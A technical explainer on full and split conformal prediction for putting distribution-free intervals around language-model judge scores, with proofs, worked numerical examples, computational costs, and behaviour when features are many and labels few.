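# Full conformal prediction for language-model scores: distribution-free intervals, their computation and their limits under shift

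## What does a prediction interval around a model's score promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an interval around a model's numerical prediction that contains the true value with a probability the user picks in advance. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution or the quality of the model. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s on for the learning algorithms of that time, and researchers now also apply it to numbers that language models produce.

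One such number is the rating a language model gives a text. Developers often use these ratings in place of a human reader's, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. Suppose the model rates the coherence of a summary at 3.8 out of 5, and the user wants a range around 3.8 that contains the human rating nine times in ten. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their data include SummEval, 1,600 summaries that three people each rated from 1 to 5 on consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance, and they took the mean of the three ratings as the truth.

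The 3.8 is the output score, ŷ, a number that a language model produces or that someone computes from its outputs. Judges usually write whole numbers. A value like 3.8 comes from combining the probabilities that the model assigns to the ratings 1 to 5, for instance by averaging the ratings with those probabilities as weights. The mean human rating is the reference label, y, which the interval should contain. A nonconformity score measures how badly a label fits the prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute residual |y − ŷ|, which is 0.5 if the three people's ratings average 3.3. The word "score" therefore has two different meanings here, both of them standard.

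"Nine times in ten" also has a technical name. Let α be the error rate the user will tolerate, here 0.1. An interval has marginal coverage at level 1 − α if

P(the interval contains y) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability runs over both the random draw of the labelled data behind the interval and the random draw of the new query.

### Confidence intervals and stated confidence

A prediction interval is a range for one new label, while a confidence interval is a range for a fixed feature of the population, most often an average. Suppose that summaries the judge scores at about 3.8 have human ratings that average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 400 labelled summaries, a 90% confidence interval for the average runs from about 3.66 to 3.74, and more labels shrink it towards a point. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a 90% prediction interval for the next summary's rating has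 to extend about 0.8 to either side of the average, and more labels will not make it narrower.

The same contrast appears in data on judges. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters and a group of language-model judges rated the same 300 samples of model behaviour. On single samples, the correlation between the mean human and mean judge ratings ranged from 0.14 (for deference) to 0.60 (for guardedness). Averaging over all the samples from each of the 25 models raised the agreement substantially. The single-sample correlations are probably inflated, because the researchers chose the 300 samples to spread the judges' ratings widely. So a judge that ranks systems well on average may still be far off on a single new summary, which is the case a prediction interval addresses.

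Models have a poor record when asked how sure they are. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) collected models' estimates along with their own 95% credible intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Conformal calibration brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and reasoning effort. Token probabilities are also unreliable. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models made yes-or-no judgements of relevance, and every model showed over 95% confidence on both its wrong and its right judgements.

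A model's own interval can still be a useful starting point. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes a conformal correction that measures on labelled data how far the true values fall outside the model's intervals, then widens or narrows the intervals accordingly. The coverage guarantee holds regardless of how the original intervals were produced, but good original intervals need less correction and end up narrower.

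### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the common form of the method, takes little computation. It divides the labelled data into one part for fitting and another for calibration.

1. Use the fitting part to build whatever turns a query into an output score. For a judge that the user takes as it comes, there is nothing to fit, and all the labels can go to calibration.
2. For each of the n calibration points, compute the residual Rᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|.
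3. Sort the n residuals and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This residual is the threshold, q.
4. For a new query with output score ŷ, return the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Suppose the user has 19 calibration residuals and wants α = 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest residual, which is the second largest. If the three largest are 0.78, 0.9 and 1.3, the threshold is 0.9, and the summary with output score 3.8 gets the interval from 2.9 to 4.7. The mean of three whole-number ratings moves in steps of a third, so the only labels in that range are 3, 3⅓, 3⅔, 4, 4⅓ and 4⅔, and the user can report 3 to 4⅔. A second summary with output score 2.1 gets the interval from 1.2 to 3.0. The plain absolute residual gives every query an interval of the same width.

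The rule counts residuals from the smallest up. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which puts split conformal intervals around the ratings of several judges, prints "largest" where the word should be "smallest". With 19 residuals, following that wording would mean picking the second smallest, and the interval would contain the human rating one time in ten.

Calibration happens once, and the same q then serves for every later query, but it requires labels held out from fitting. Residuals on data used to fit the model tend to be too small, and Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals built from them can fall far short of their nominal coverage. If a model has enough free parameters to fit every training label exactly, its training residuals are all zero, and so is the width of the interval, whatever errors the model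 makes on new queries.

### Why the guarantee holds

The argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration points and the new point in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, although these are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example that is neither of these. Two variables take the values (0, 1) and (1, 0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. Learning that the first is 0 raises the chance that the second is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4, so the two are dependent, but they are exchangeable because swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

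For the judge, exchangeability holds if the user draws 20 summaries at random from one pool, has people rate 19 of them, and wants an interval for the twentieth. It can fail if the 19 summarize last year's news articles and the twentieth summarizes a legal contract.

We can't compute Rₙ₊₁, the residual of the new summary, until we have its human rating. But the interval contains that rating exactly when Rₙ₊₁ ≤ q, so we only need to find how often a new residual is no larger than the k-th smallest of n old ones.

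If we treat the fitted model as fixed, each residual comes from the same formula applied to exchangeable points, so the n + 1 residuals are also exchangeable. If no two residuals are equal and we sort them from smallest to largest, the new one is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1).

Standing among the first k is the same event as Rₙ₊₁ ≤ q. If the new residual is at most q, then at most k − 1 calibration residuals lie below it, and its place is k or earlier. If it exceeds q, then at least k calibration residuals lie below it, and its place is k + 1 or later. So, provided that k is no larger than n,

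P(the interval contains y) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1).

Rounding up never lowers a number and raises it by less than 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds at once:

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains y) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The formula for k uses n + 1 because the new point's residual is ranked together with the n calibration residuals. With 10 calibration residuals, the plain 90th percentile would be the ninth smallest, and using it would give coverage of only 9/11, or 82%.

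Ties between residuals can raise the coverage but never lower it. If ties are broken at random, the new residual's rank is again uniform, so the lower bound still holds. The interval, however, keeps every label whose residual equals q, including those that random tie-breaking would exclude, so coverage may exceed the upper bound. Ties are common when the judge gives whole numbers and the label is a mean of three whole numbers, because the residual can then take only 13 values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and so on up to 4). Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with ties the excess coverage is at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new residual ties with an old one. Lei and colleagues point out that a random tie-breaking rule restores the original bound.

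In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) credit the lower bound to Vovk and colleagues and the upper bound to Lei and colleagues. Their experiment on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections shows how tight these bounds are. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They repeated this for 5,000 random splits. With a target of 90%, the average coverage on test points from the same distribution was 90.2%. The formula k/(n + 1), with about 375 calibration points, also gives 90.2%.

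### How few labels are enough

The proof required k to be at most n. With 8 residuals and α = 0.1, (8 + 1) × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to k = 9, but a list of eight has no ninth smallest member. Using the largest of the eight as the threshold would give coverage of 8/9, or 88.9%, which is below the 90% target, because the new residual is the largest of all nine with probability 1/9.

A more generous rule, such as setting the threshold at twice the largest of the eight residuals, could reach the target coverage for some distributions but not for all. For any rule that computes a finite threshold from eight residuals, one can construct a distribution with a tail so heavy that the largest of nine residuals nearly always exceeds the threshold computed from the other eight. The new residual is the largest of the nine about one time in nine, so coverage is again close to 88.9%. The method therefore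 sets q to infinity and returns every possible label. On a scale from 1 to 5, that means the whole scale, which is certain to contain the human rating but gives the user no information about it.

A finite threshold exists when α ≥ 1/(n + 1), a condition that appears in the proof in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). The minimum is 9 labels for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%. Just above the minimum, the rule moves in rather large steps, as the values for α = 0.1 show.

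| Calibration residuals | Threshold | Coverage without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | infinite | 100% (every possible label) |
| 9 | 9th smallest (the largest) | 90.0% |
| 10 | 10th smallest (the largest) | 90.9% |
| 18 | 18th smallest (the largest) | 94.7% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 90.0% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% |

With 9 to 18 labels, the threshold is the largest residual, so one badly misjudged summary in the calibration set determines the width of every interval. With 19, the threshold is the second-largest residual. In practice, people use far more labels. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, consider around 1,000 examples a reasonable calibration set. The guarantee doesn't require that many, but coverage varies around its average from one calibration set to another, and it varies less when the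 sets are large.

### What the average hides

The guarantee applies to the procedure, before anyone has seen the data. Once the interval is 2.9 to 4.7 and three people have rated the summary, the rating is either inside or outside. If the procedure is repeated, with new calibration summaries, a new q and a new summary to score each time, the interval will contain the rating at least nine times in ten on average.

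The coverage guarantee is also an average over kinds of query. Suppose that 90% of the queries are summaries of news and 10% are summaries of dialogues, and that the intervals contain the human rating for 95% of the news summaries but only 45% of the dialogue summaries. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds. A user who cares about dialogues wants conditional coverage, which is coverage for a given kind of query. Calibrating each group separately can achieve this for a few large groups. But Lei and colleagues note that no interval of finite length can achieve it for every individual query at once without further assumptions about the data and the model.

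The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the judge. A judge that gave every summary a 3 would still get valid intervals. Its residuals would be the distances of the human ratings from 3, so if those ratings varied a lot, the interval would cover most of the scale. Better predictions have smaller residuals and so narrower intervals. Because the guarantee holds either way, the method can be used with almost any predictor. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, mention nearest-neighbour methods, support-vector machines and ridge regression. Coverage alone is also a poor way to compare two judges, because both will reach 90% if the data are exchangeable, and they will differ in the width of their intervals.

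### Where the method came from

*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) presented the earliest version of conformal prediction. It modified the support-vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, so that each prediction came with a measure of the evidence for it. Vovk, Gammerman and their students extended the idea over the following years, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the general theory in the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the statistical roots back to the 1940s, when Samuel Wilks described tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain a chosen share of a population.

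The first versions were slow because they repeated all the computations for every new query. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues avoided this with the split form, described in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*. They divided the labelled examples into a "proper training set" and a calibration set, fitted a ridge regression once on the training set, and used the absolute residual to measure what they called strangeness. This took only slightly more computation than the regression itself.

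The interval can also be found by testing each candidate label. The p-value of a candidate y is the number of residuals at least as large as |y − ŷ|, including the candidate's own, divided by n + 1. The interval keeps the candidates whose p-value exceeds α. In the example with 19 residuals, the candidate 4⅔ has a residual of about 0.87. Two calibration residuals are at least that large (0.9 and 1.3), so its p-value is 3/20, or 0.15, and the interval includes it. The candidate 5 has a residual of 1.2, and only the calibration residual of 1.3 is larger. Its p-value is 2/20, which equals α (0.10), so the interval excludes it. The threshold of 0.9 gave the same results. Full conformal prediction, the older form, also tests each candidate, but it refits the model each time with the new query and the candidate label added to the data.

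## How does full conformal prediction work, and why is it expensive?

Split conformal prediction holds labels back because residuals on training data are too small. Full conformal prediction holds none back and instead puts the new query into the fit, so that the model adapts to all n + 1 points alike. Nobody knows the new label yet, so the method tries every possible one. For each candidate label y:

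1. Add the new query, with y as its label, to the n labelled points.
2. Fit the model on all n + 1 points.
3. Compute the n + 1 residuals of this fit.
4. Find the rank of the candidate's residual, which is one plus the number of residuals strictly smaller than it.
5. Keep y if the rank is at most k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, the same k as in split conformal prediction.

The remaining labels form the prediction set. If the set has gaps, the user can report the range from its lowest to its highest label without losing coverage.

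The core idea of full conformal prediction, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, is that a loop over all possible labels must reach the true one. On that pass, the data are n + 1 real, exchangeable points, and the model has treated them all alike. Their residuals are therefore exchangeable, so the same ranking argument as for split conformal prediction guarantees coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the passes with wrong labels don't affect coverage. Those passes only determine how many wrong labels stay in the set, and so how wide it is.

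### An example with four labels

Suppose a simple predictor ignores the query and always predicts the mean of the labels. The labels are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and α = 0.2. Then k = ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so the method excludes a candidate only if its residual is strictly the largest of the five. On an integer scale from 1 to 5, the method fits the predictor five times, once for each candidate score.

| Candidate | Refitted mean | Residuals of 2, 3, 3, 4 | Candidate's residual | p-value | Kept |
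|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 1.4 | 1.6 | 1/5 | no |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 | 0.8 | 3/5 | yes |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0, 0.0, 0.0, 1.0 | 0.0 | 5/5 | yes |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 | 3/5 | yes |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.6 | 1/5 | no |

The set is 2, 3 and 4. If the label could be any real number, a little algebra would replace the loop. The refitted mean is (12 + y)/5, which equals 3 + (y − 3)/5, so the candidate pulls the mean a fifth of the way towards itself. Its own residual is then 4/5 of its distance from 3. For y above 3, the largest of the other residuals belongs to the label 2 and equals 1 + (y − 3)/5. The candidate stays as long as

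(4/5)(y − 3) ≤ 1 + (y − 3)/5,

which means y − 3 ≤ 5/3. The same calculation applies below 3, so the interval runs from about 1.33 to 4.67.

Without the refit, the mean would stay at 3, the largest residual would be 1, and the interval would run only from 2 to 4. For this predictor, the interval without refitting always lies inside the full conformal one. If the labels come from a continuous distribution, the full conformal interval covers the new label exactly 80% of the time, and the shorter one does so less often. Split conformal prediction can't give a useful interval here, because at α = 0.2 it needs all four labels for calibration, which leaves none for computing the mean.

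### Why the fit must be symmetric

Full conformal prediction requires symmetric fitting, which means that reordering the data points does not change the fitted model. The new query always enters at the end of the list, so if the fitting procedure treats the last point differently, the residuals are no longer exchangeable even if the data are.

A procedure that treats the last point differently from the others can make the prediction set too large or too small. If it predicts the last point's label for every query, the candidate's residual is always zero, so every candidate survives and the set is the whole scale. If it instead drops the last point and fits the other n exactly, their residuals are all zero, and the only surviving label is the model's own prediction. With continuous labels, the coverage could then be zero.

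Asymmetric procedures used in practice are less extreme. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) mentions regressions that give recent points more weight, models that discard everything before the last detected change in the data, and models that use the previous label as an input. Fine-tuning a language model in one pass over examples in date order is also asymmetric. Preprocessing counts as part of the fit too. A developer who standardizes the features with means and standard deviations from only the n labelled points treats the new query differently from the rest.

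Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, explain that symmetry need only hold in distribution, so a random fitting procedure can satisfy it. Stochastic gradient descent does if it draws the data points uniformly at random. For a procedure that depends on order, shuffling all n + 1 points before the fit restores symmetry but loses any information in the order. Barber and colleagues propose a change that disturbs the order less, which is to swap the new query with the point at a randomly chosen one of the n + 1 positions. This keeps the full guarantee for exchangeable data, but it can still reduce accuracy when the last position matters a great deal, as in a model that predicts from the previous label.

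Symmetry guarantees marginal coverage but not training-conditional coverage, which is the coverage that one particular labelled dataset delivers over future queries. This matters to anyone who pays for one set of human ratings and relies on it for thousands of queries. For split conformal prediction, Bian and Barber cite Vovk's bound that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled data, the error rate on future queries is at most α + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of calibration points. With 1,000 calibration labels, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, coverage is at least 86% for at least 95% of datasets.

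They prove that full conformal prediction has no such bound without further assumptions. Whenever no single query has positive probability, there is a symmetric fitting procedure for which a fraction of datasets close to α give almost no coverage and the rest give almost complete coverage, so the average is still 1 − α. This is a worst case, not a prediction about ordinary regressions, and at α = 0.1 the theorem's formula is informative only above roughly 38,000 labels. But coverage was also highly variable in their experiments when the fitted model was unstable, meaning that small changes in the data changed its predictions a lot.

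### Counting the fits

Full conformal prediction fits a model for every combination of query and candidate label, whereas split conformal prediction fits one model for all queries. With 1,000 queries and 100 candidates each, the full method requires 100,000 fits. It also requires many more predictions, according to the comparison of computation in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019). With 500 labelled points, the 100,000 models make about 50 million predictions in total, compared with about 1,500 for the split method.

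Whether this is too much depends on how long the model takes to fit. At a millisecond per fit, the loop takes under two minutes. At a minute per fit it takes ten weeks, and at an hour per fit more than 11 years. The fits don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

Some methods reduce computation by testing fewer candidates, without changing the model. If the prediction set is a single interval, repeated halving can locate its ends, and *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) shows that the number of refits grows only with the logarithm of the precision. For example, narrowing a gap of 4 rating points to less than 0.01 takes nine halvings. For classification, *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) uses a fast preliminary procedure to select a subset of the labels and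 runs the full method only on those. For a few fitting methods, such as ridge regression, a formula replaces the loop over candidates.

### Grids for continuous labels

When a label can be any real number, there are infinitely many candidates, so in practice people test a finite grid. A common version keeps the grid points that pass and extends the set by one grid step on each side. Chen, Chun and Barber (2017), in *Discretized conformal prediction for efficient distribution-free inference*, identify two faults in this method. The set can never be narrower than two grid steps, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds, because the true label may lie in a range of values that would pass between two grid points that both fail. In their simulations, with 200 features and grids of 5 to 160 points, coverage could drop below the 90% target on the coarsest grids. The drop was larger with 400 data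 points than with 100, because more data made the residuals smaller and sometimes no grid point was close enough to the prediction to pass.

Their remedy is to round every label to the grid before fitting, both the training labels and the candidate, but compute the residuals from the unrounded labels. The fit is then symmetric, and a grid chosen in advance keeps the full 1 − α guarantee however coarse it is. If the grid instead spans the range of the observed labels, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most 2/(n + 1). Coarse rounding acts like extra noise in the training labels, so it makes the model less accurate and the interval wider.

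Rounding only the candidate breaks the symmetry. Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026), in *Approximating full conformal prediction*, simulated this shortcut with 100 labelled points and between 20 and 100 features. Coverage was close to the 90% target with few features but fell far below it as the number of features approached 100. On a real diabetes dataset, coverage was also close to the target, at 88.8%. Their correction compares the candidate with one labelled point at a time, rounding both labels, and counts how often the candidate has the larger residual. This guarantees coverage of 1 − 2α but takes about n times the computation. When the grid is the only approximation, rounding all the labels is better because it gives a stronger guarantee with less computation. The correction also applies to other approximations to the refit, where it is more useful.

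Human ratings avoid this difficulty because they have few possible values. A single rating from 1 to 5 has 5 candidates, and the mean of three such ratings has 13 (1, 1⅓, 1⅔ and so on up to 5). The loop can test every candidate, without rounding labels or missing values between grid points. For 1,000 queries, this takes 5,000 fits for single ratings or 13,000 for means of three. The list must include every label that could occur. If some texts have only two raters, their means can also fall on halves, which raises the number of candidates to 17.

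### What to refit in a language-model pipeline

Running thirteen thousand fits is trivial for a small regression but infeasible for a large network, so the amount of computation depends on which part of the pipeline is treated as the model. A developer can refit all the language model's weights, only a small regression head on top of it, or only the threshold that turns a fixed output score into an interval.

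Refitting all the weights for 1,000 queries would take 13,000 fine-tuning runs, or about a year and a half on one machine at an hour per run. In *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025) say retraining for every candidate is infeasible for deep networks, so they estimate its effect instead. In *From predictions to confidence intervals*, Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) avoid retraining by putting the labelled examples into a transformer's input.

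Even with unlimited computation, refitting everything might not help. A large network can fit a few hundred labels exactly, including a false label for the new query. Every residual is then zero for every candidate label, so all the ranks tie and the prediction set is the whole scale. This set satisfies the coverage guarantee but tells the user nothing about the label. This is why *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* lists full conformal prediction as covering more often than intended when the model overfits.

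Refitting a regression head takes far less computation. The frozen language model processes each text once and turns it into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Only the small model that maps those numbers to a rating needs refitting. Such heads exist for evaluation, although not for conformal intervals. *BoRP* (2026) describes one that predicts a score from 1 to 5 for a user's session with a chatbot. It compresses the hidden state to five components and learns from 700 human annotations. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) likewise trains small probes on the internal activations of a frozen judge. With 700 labelled texts and 1,000 queries, the language model would run 1,700 times, and the 13,000 refits would involve only the head.

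Fitting the head once on the 700 labels and calibrating on the same 700 can compromise exchangeability, as *LATA* (2026) warns for medical image classifiers. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), in the same field, keeps the method valid by refitting a linear classifier on the frozen large model's features for each candidate label. Every step that uses labels must be repeated in each refit. In *BoRP*, for example, that would include resampling the training data to stop middling scores from dominating.

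Freezing the model prevents its hidden states from adapting to the task. If they contain no information about factual consistency, for example, no head can recover it, and the intervals will be wide.

Refitting only the threshold takes even less computation. When the output score is fixed and the nonconformity score is the plain absolute residual, a candidate label changes neither the prediction nor the other residuals. The threshold is therefore the same for every candidate, and full conformal prediction gives exactly the split conformal interval, with all the labels used for calibration. A threshold that varies with the query does need refitting for each candidate. When only the threshold is refitted, the labels cannot correct the score itself. If a judge rates every text about half a point too high, the interval has to be wide enough to cover that error, whereas a head could learn to subtract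 it.

### When freezing is legitimate

Freezing the language model preserves the guarantee if the model was neither trained nor selected on the labelled items. The exact condition, given by Angelopoulos and colleagues, is that the labelled points and the new point must be exchangeable conditional on the data used to train or select the frozen model. That data need not resemble the texts being scored. A model trained on web pages and code can be used to build valid intervals for summary ratings, because it treats the labelled summaries and the new one in the same way.

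Training on the labelled items breaks the condition. If the human ratings were in the training data, the model may reproduce them, so its residuals on those items are too small and the interval is too narrow for a new text. Public benchmarks carry this risk, and testing on the benchmark itself can miss it. If a researcher randomly splits a memorized benchmark into calibration and test items, the model has memorized both parts, so they remain exchangeable and coverage is 90%. Coverage falls short only on texts from outside the benchmark.

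Selection causes the same problem, but is harder to notice. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the labelled items and keeps the one with the smallest residuals. Part of that prompt's advantage is luck on those items, which does not carry over to the new query. The developer can instead choose the prompt on separate items, which uses up labels, or repeat the choice as part of the refit for each candidate label, using all n + 1 points. The second option requires running the language model just once on every text with each of the 20 prompts, because the output scores do not depend on the candidate label.

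A frozen model must keep its inference settings fixed as well as its weights. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found, across eight small language models, that changing the temperature or the numerical precision of the weights after calibration can alter the distribution of nonconformity scores.

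## What does full conformal prediction gain when features are many and labels few?

The hidden state that a regression head takes as input often has several thousand features, while a developer may have only a few hundred human ratings to use as labels. When the number of features d is comparable to the number of labels n, the head's residuals on the labelled texts are much smaller than its errors on new texts, and setting labels aside for calibration makes the head much less accurate.

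### Why training residuals are too small

In the earlier example with four labels, the candidate pulled the refitted mean towards itself, which shrank its own residual. Linear regression does the same to every point. The leverage of a text, h, is the amount by which its prediction moves when its own label moves by one unit, and

fitted residual = (1 − h) × leave-one-out residual,

where the leave-one-out residual is the error on that text of a model fitted without it. The identity is exact for least squares and for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. In a least-squares fit the leverages add up to d, so they average d/n. With 700 labels, 70 features shrink the residuals by about 10%, and 350 features halve them. Once d reaches n, the model can fit every label exactly.

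Fitting shrinks the training residuals but not the error on a new text, so an uncorrected interval that takes its width from those residuals is too narrow. If the features are independent and normal and the errors are also normal, its coverage at a 90% target is close to the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ±1.645 × (1 − d/n). The table applies this to a least-squares head with 700 ratings and a noise standard deviation of 0.5 rating points. It also gives the width that an interval around the prediction needs for 90% coverage, which is 2 × 1.645 × 0.5 × √(1 + d/(m − d − 1)) for a head fitted on m labels.

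| Features | Coverage of the uncorrected interval | Width needed, head fitted on 700 labels | Width needed, head fitted on 350 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.8% | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| 70 | 86.1% | 1.73 | 1.84 |
| 175 | 78.3% | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| 300 | 65.3% | 2.18 | 4.39 |

Full conformal prediction fits on all 700 labels, so its results are close to those in the third column. If split conformal prediction holds out half the labels, its results are close to those in the last column. With 300 features, the split conformal interval would be longer than the whole scale from 1 to 5.

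The full method corrects the coverage by shrinking the candidate's residual as well. A candidate stays in the set as long as (1 − h) times its distance from the original prediction is within the threshold, so the interval reaches out to the threshold divided by 1 − h. With a leverage of 0.25, that is a third further than the uncorrected interval. (The other residuals also change a little with the candidate, but with many labels the effect is small.)

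With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which is beyond the last row of the table, least squares would fit all 700 ratings exactly. A ridge penalty prevents this by lowering the leverages. If they average 0.3, the head overfits about as much as a least-squares head with 210 features. The head in *BoRP* uses five components and 700 annotations, so it would belong in the top row if the compression to five components doesn't use the ratings. If the compression does use them, it overfits too.

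### How much narrower full intervals are

Lei and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of simulated data. The easiest has a linear relation between features and label, independent normal features and normal noise. Another has a nonlinear relation and noise so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite. The hardest has a linear relation, correlated features and heavy-tailed noise whose size depends on the features. The target coverage was 90%, and the split method used half the labels for fitting. They averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

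| Data | Model and size | Full: width (coverage) | Split: width (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | Least squares, n = 100, d = 10 | 3.53 (90.4%) | 3.84 (90.5%) |
| Nonlinear, heavy tails | Least squares, n = 100, d = 10 | 6.59 (91.5%) | 7.38 (89.8%) |
| Linear, correlated features, heavy tails | Least squares, n = 100, d = 10 | 20.6 (90.4%) | 24.9 (89.6%) |
| Linear, normal noise | Ridge, n = 500, d = 490 | 3.35 (90.3%) | 3.38 (90.7%) |
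| Nonlinear, heavy tails | Ridge, n = 500, d = 490 | 5.95 (90.5%) | 5.89 (89.5%) |
| Linear, correlated features, heavy tails | Ridge, n = 500, d = 490 | 15.5 (90.6%) | 15.0 (90.2%) |

With 10 features, the full intervals were 8% to 17% narrower. With 490 features and a ridge penalty, the full method showed no gain, since the differences were about the size of their standard errors, though one might expect a larger gain in this setting. The full method took about 1,080 times as long (167.2 against 0.155, probably in seconds).

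The test errors explain the missing gain, at least for the linear data with normal noise. The ridge model's mean squared error on new points was 1.009 with either 250 or 500 labels, and the noise alone contributes 1. A model can't estimate 490 coefficients that well from 250 labels if they matter much, so the features must have carried very little signal, and the extra labels had almost nothing to improve. This is a reason not to assume that full conformal prediction always helps when d is large, but it doesn't show whether the method would help a head whose accuracy is still rising with more ratings.

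Lei and colleagues also ran least squares without a penalty at n = 500 and d = 490. The split method cannot be used here because it fits the model on only 250 labels, too few to determine 490 coefficients. On the linear data with normal noise, the full conformal intervals had an average width of 8.05 and covered 90.3% of new labels. The classical formula for normal errors gave a width of 24.2 and coverage of 86.7%. The jackknife, which puts the quantile of the leave-one-out residuals around the ordinary prediction, gave a width of 26.1 and coverage of 88.3%.

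I would not credit the refitting with that threefold difference.

The prediction error of least squares has a standard deviation of about 7.4 in this setting, so an interval around the prediction must be about 24 long to cover 90% of labels. Adding one more point to the fit barely changes that length. The finite grid of candidate labels is a more likely cause of shorter intervals. A grid that spans only the plausible labels shortens long intervals without losing coverage, because hardly any label falls outside it. A rating scale limits length in the same way, since no interval on a scale from 1 to 5 can be longer than 4.

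The gain is clearer in a simulation from *Building Conformal Prediction Intervals with Approximate Message Passing* (Clarté and Zdeborová, 2024), with 100 labels and 50 normally distributed features. The full method used leave-one-out residuals as nonconformity scores. With a ridge penalty of 1, the average interval width was 3.7 for full conformal prediction and 4.4 for split. With a much weaker penalty of 0.01, the averages were 4.4 and 5.7, so the full intervals were 23% narrower. With the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, they were 3.9 and 4.3. The split widths also varied about twice as much as the full widths.

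*Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) covers labels with fixed limits, such as ratings. In its simulations, the full intervals were substantially narrower than the split intervals in all settings. With 50 labels, their coverage was also closer to the 90% target, though this gap in coverage shrank as the number of labels grew. Rounding may explain part of the gap. If the split method calibrates on 25 of the 50 labels, its expected coverage is 24/26, or 92.3%, while the full method's is 46/51, or 90.2%.

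### Ridge regression when features grow with labels

Most large-sample theory keeps the number of features d fixed while the number of labels n grows. The fitted model then converges, its training residuals become distributed like its errors on new data, and the uncorrected interval reaches the target coverage with a single fit. Gibbs and Candès (2025) point out in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* that this argument leaves no reason to do the extra computation full conformal prediction requires. They instead let d and n grow together so that d/n tends to a constant. The estimated coefficients then do not converge, and their distance from the true ones tends to a positive number, N.

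The model is ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared residual plus τ times the sum of the squared coefficients.

1. The fitted residual of a point is its leave-one-out residual times 1 minus its leverage, as above.
2. With many features, the leverage depends almost entirely on the overall size of the point's feature vector, λ. The shrinkage factor tends to 1/(1 + 2λ²c), where c is a constant that is the same for all points. If all feature vectors have the same size, every residual shrinks by the same factor.
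3. The leave-one-out residual behaves like ε + λNZ, where ε is the noise in the label and Z is a standard normal variable. The second term is the effect of the errors in the coefficients. It is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is nearly the same for every training set.
4. In the refit with the true label, the new point's residual and the training residuals therefore follow the same limiting distribution, whichever training set the user happens to have.

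The coverage of full conformal ridge regression tends to 1 − α for a single training set, not only on average over training sets. The uncorrected interval is based on training residuals, which fitting makes smaller than the errors on new points, so its coverage tends to a value below 1 − α. Collecting more labels does not remove this shortfall if the number of features rises in proportion.

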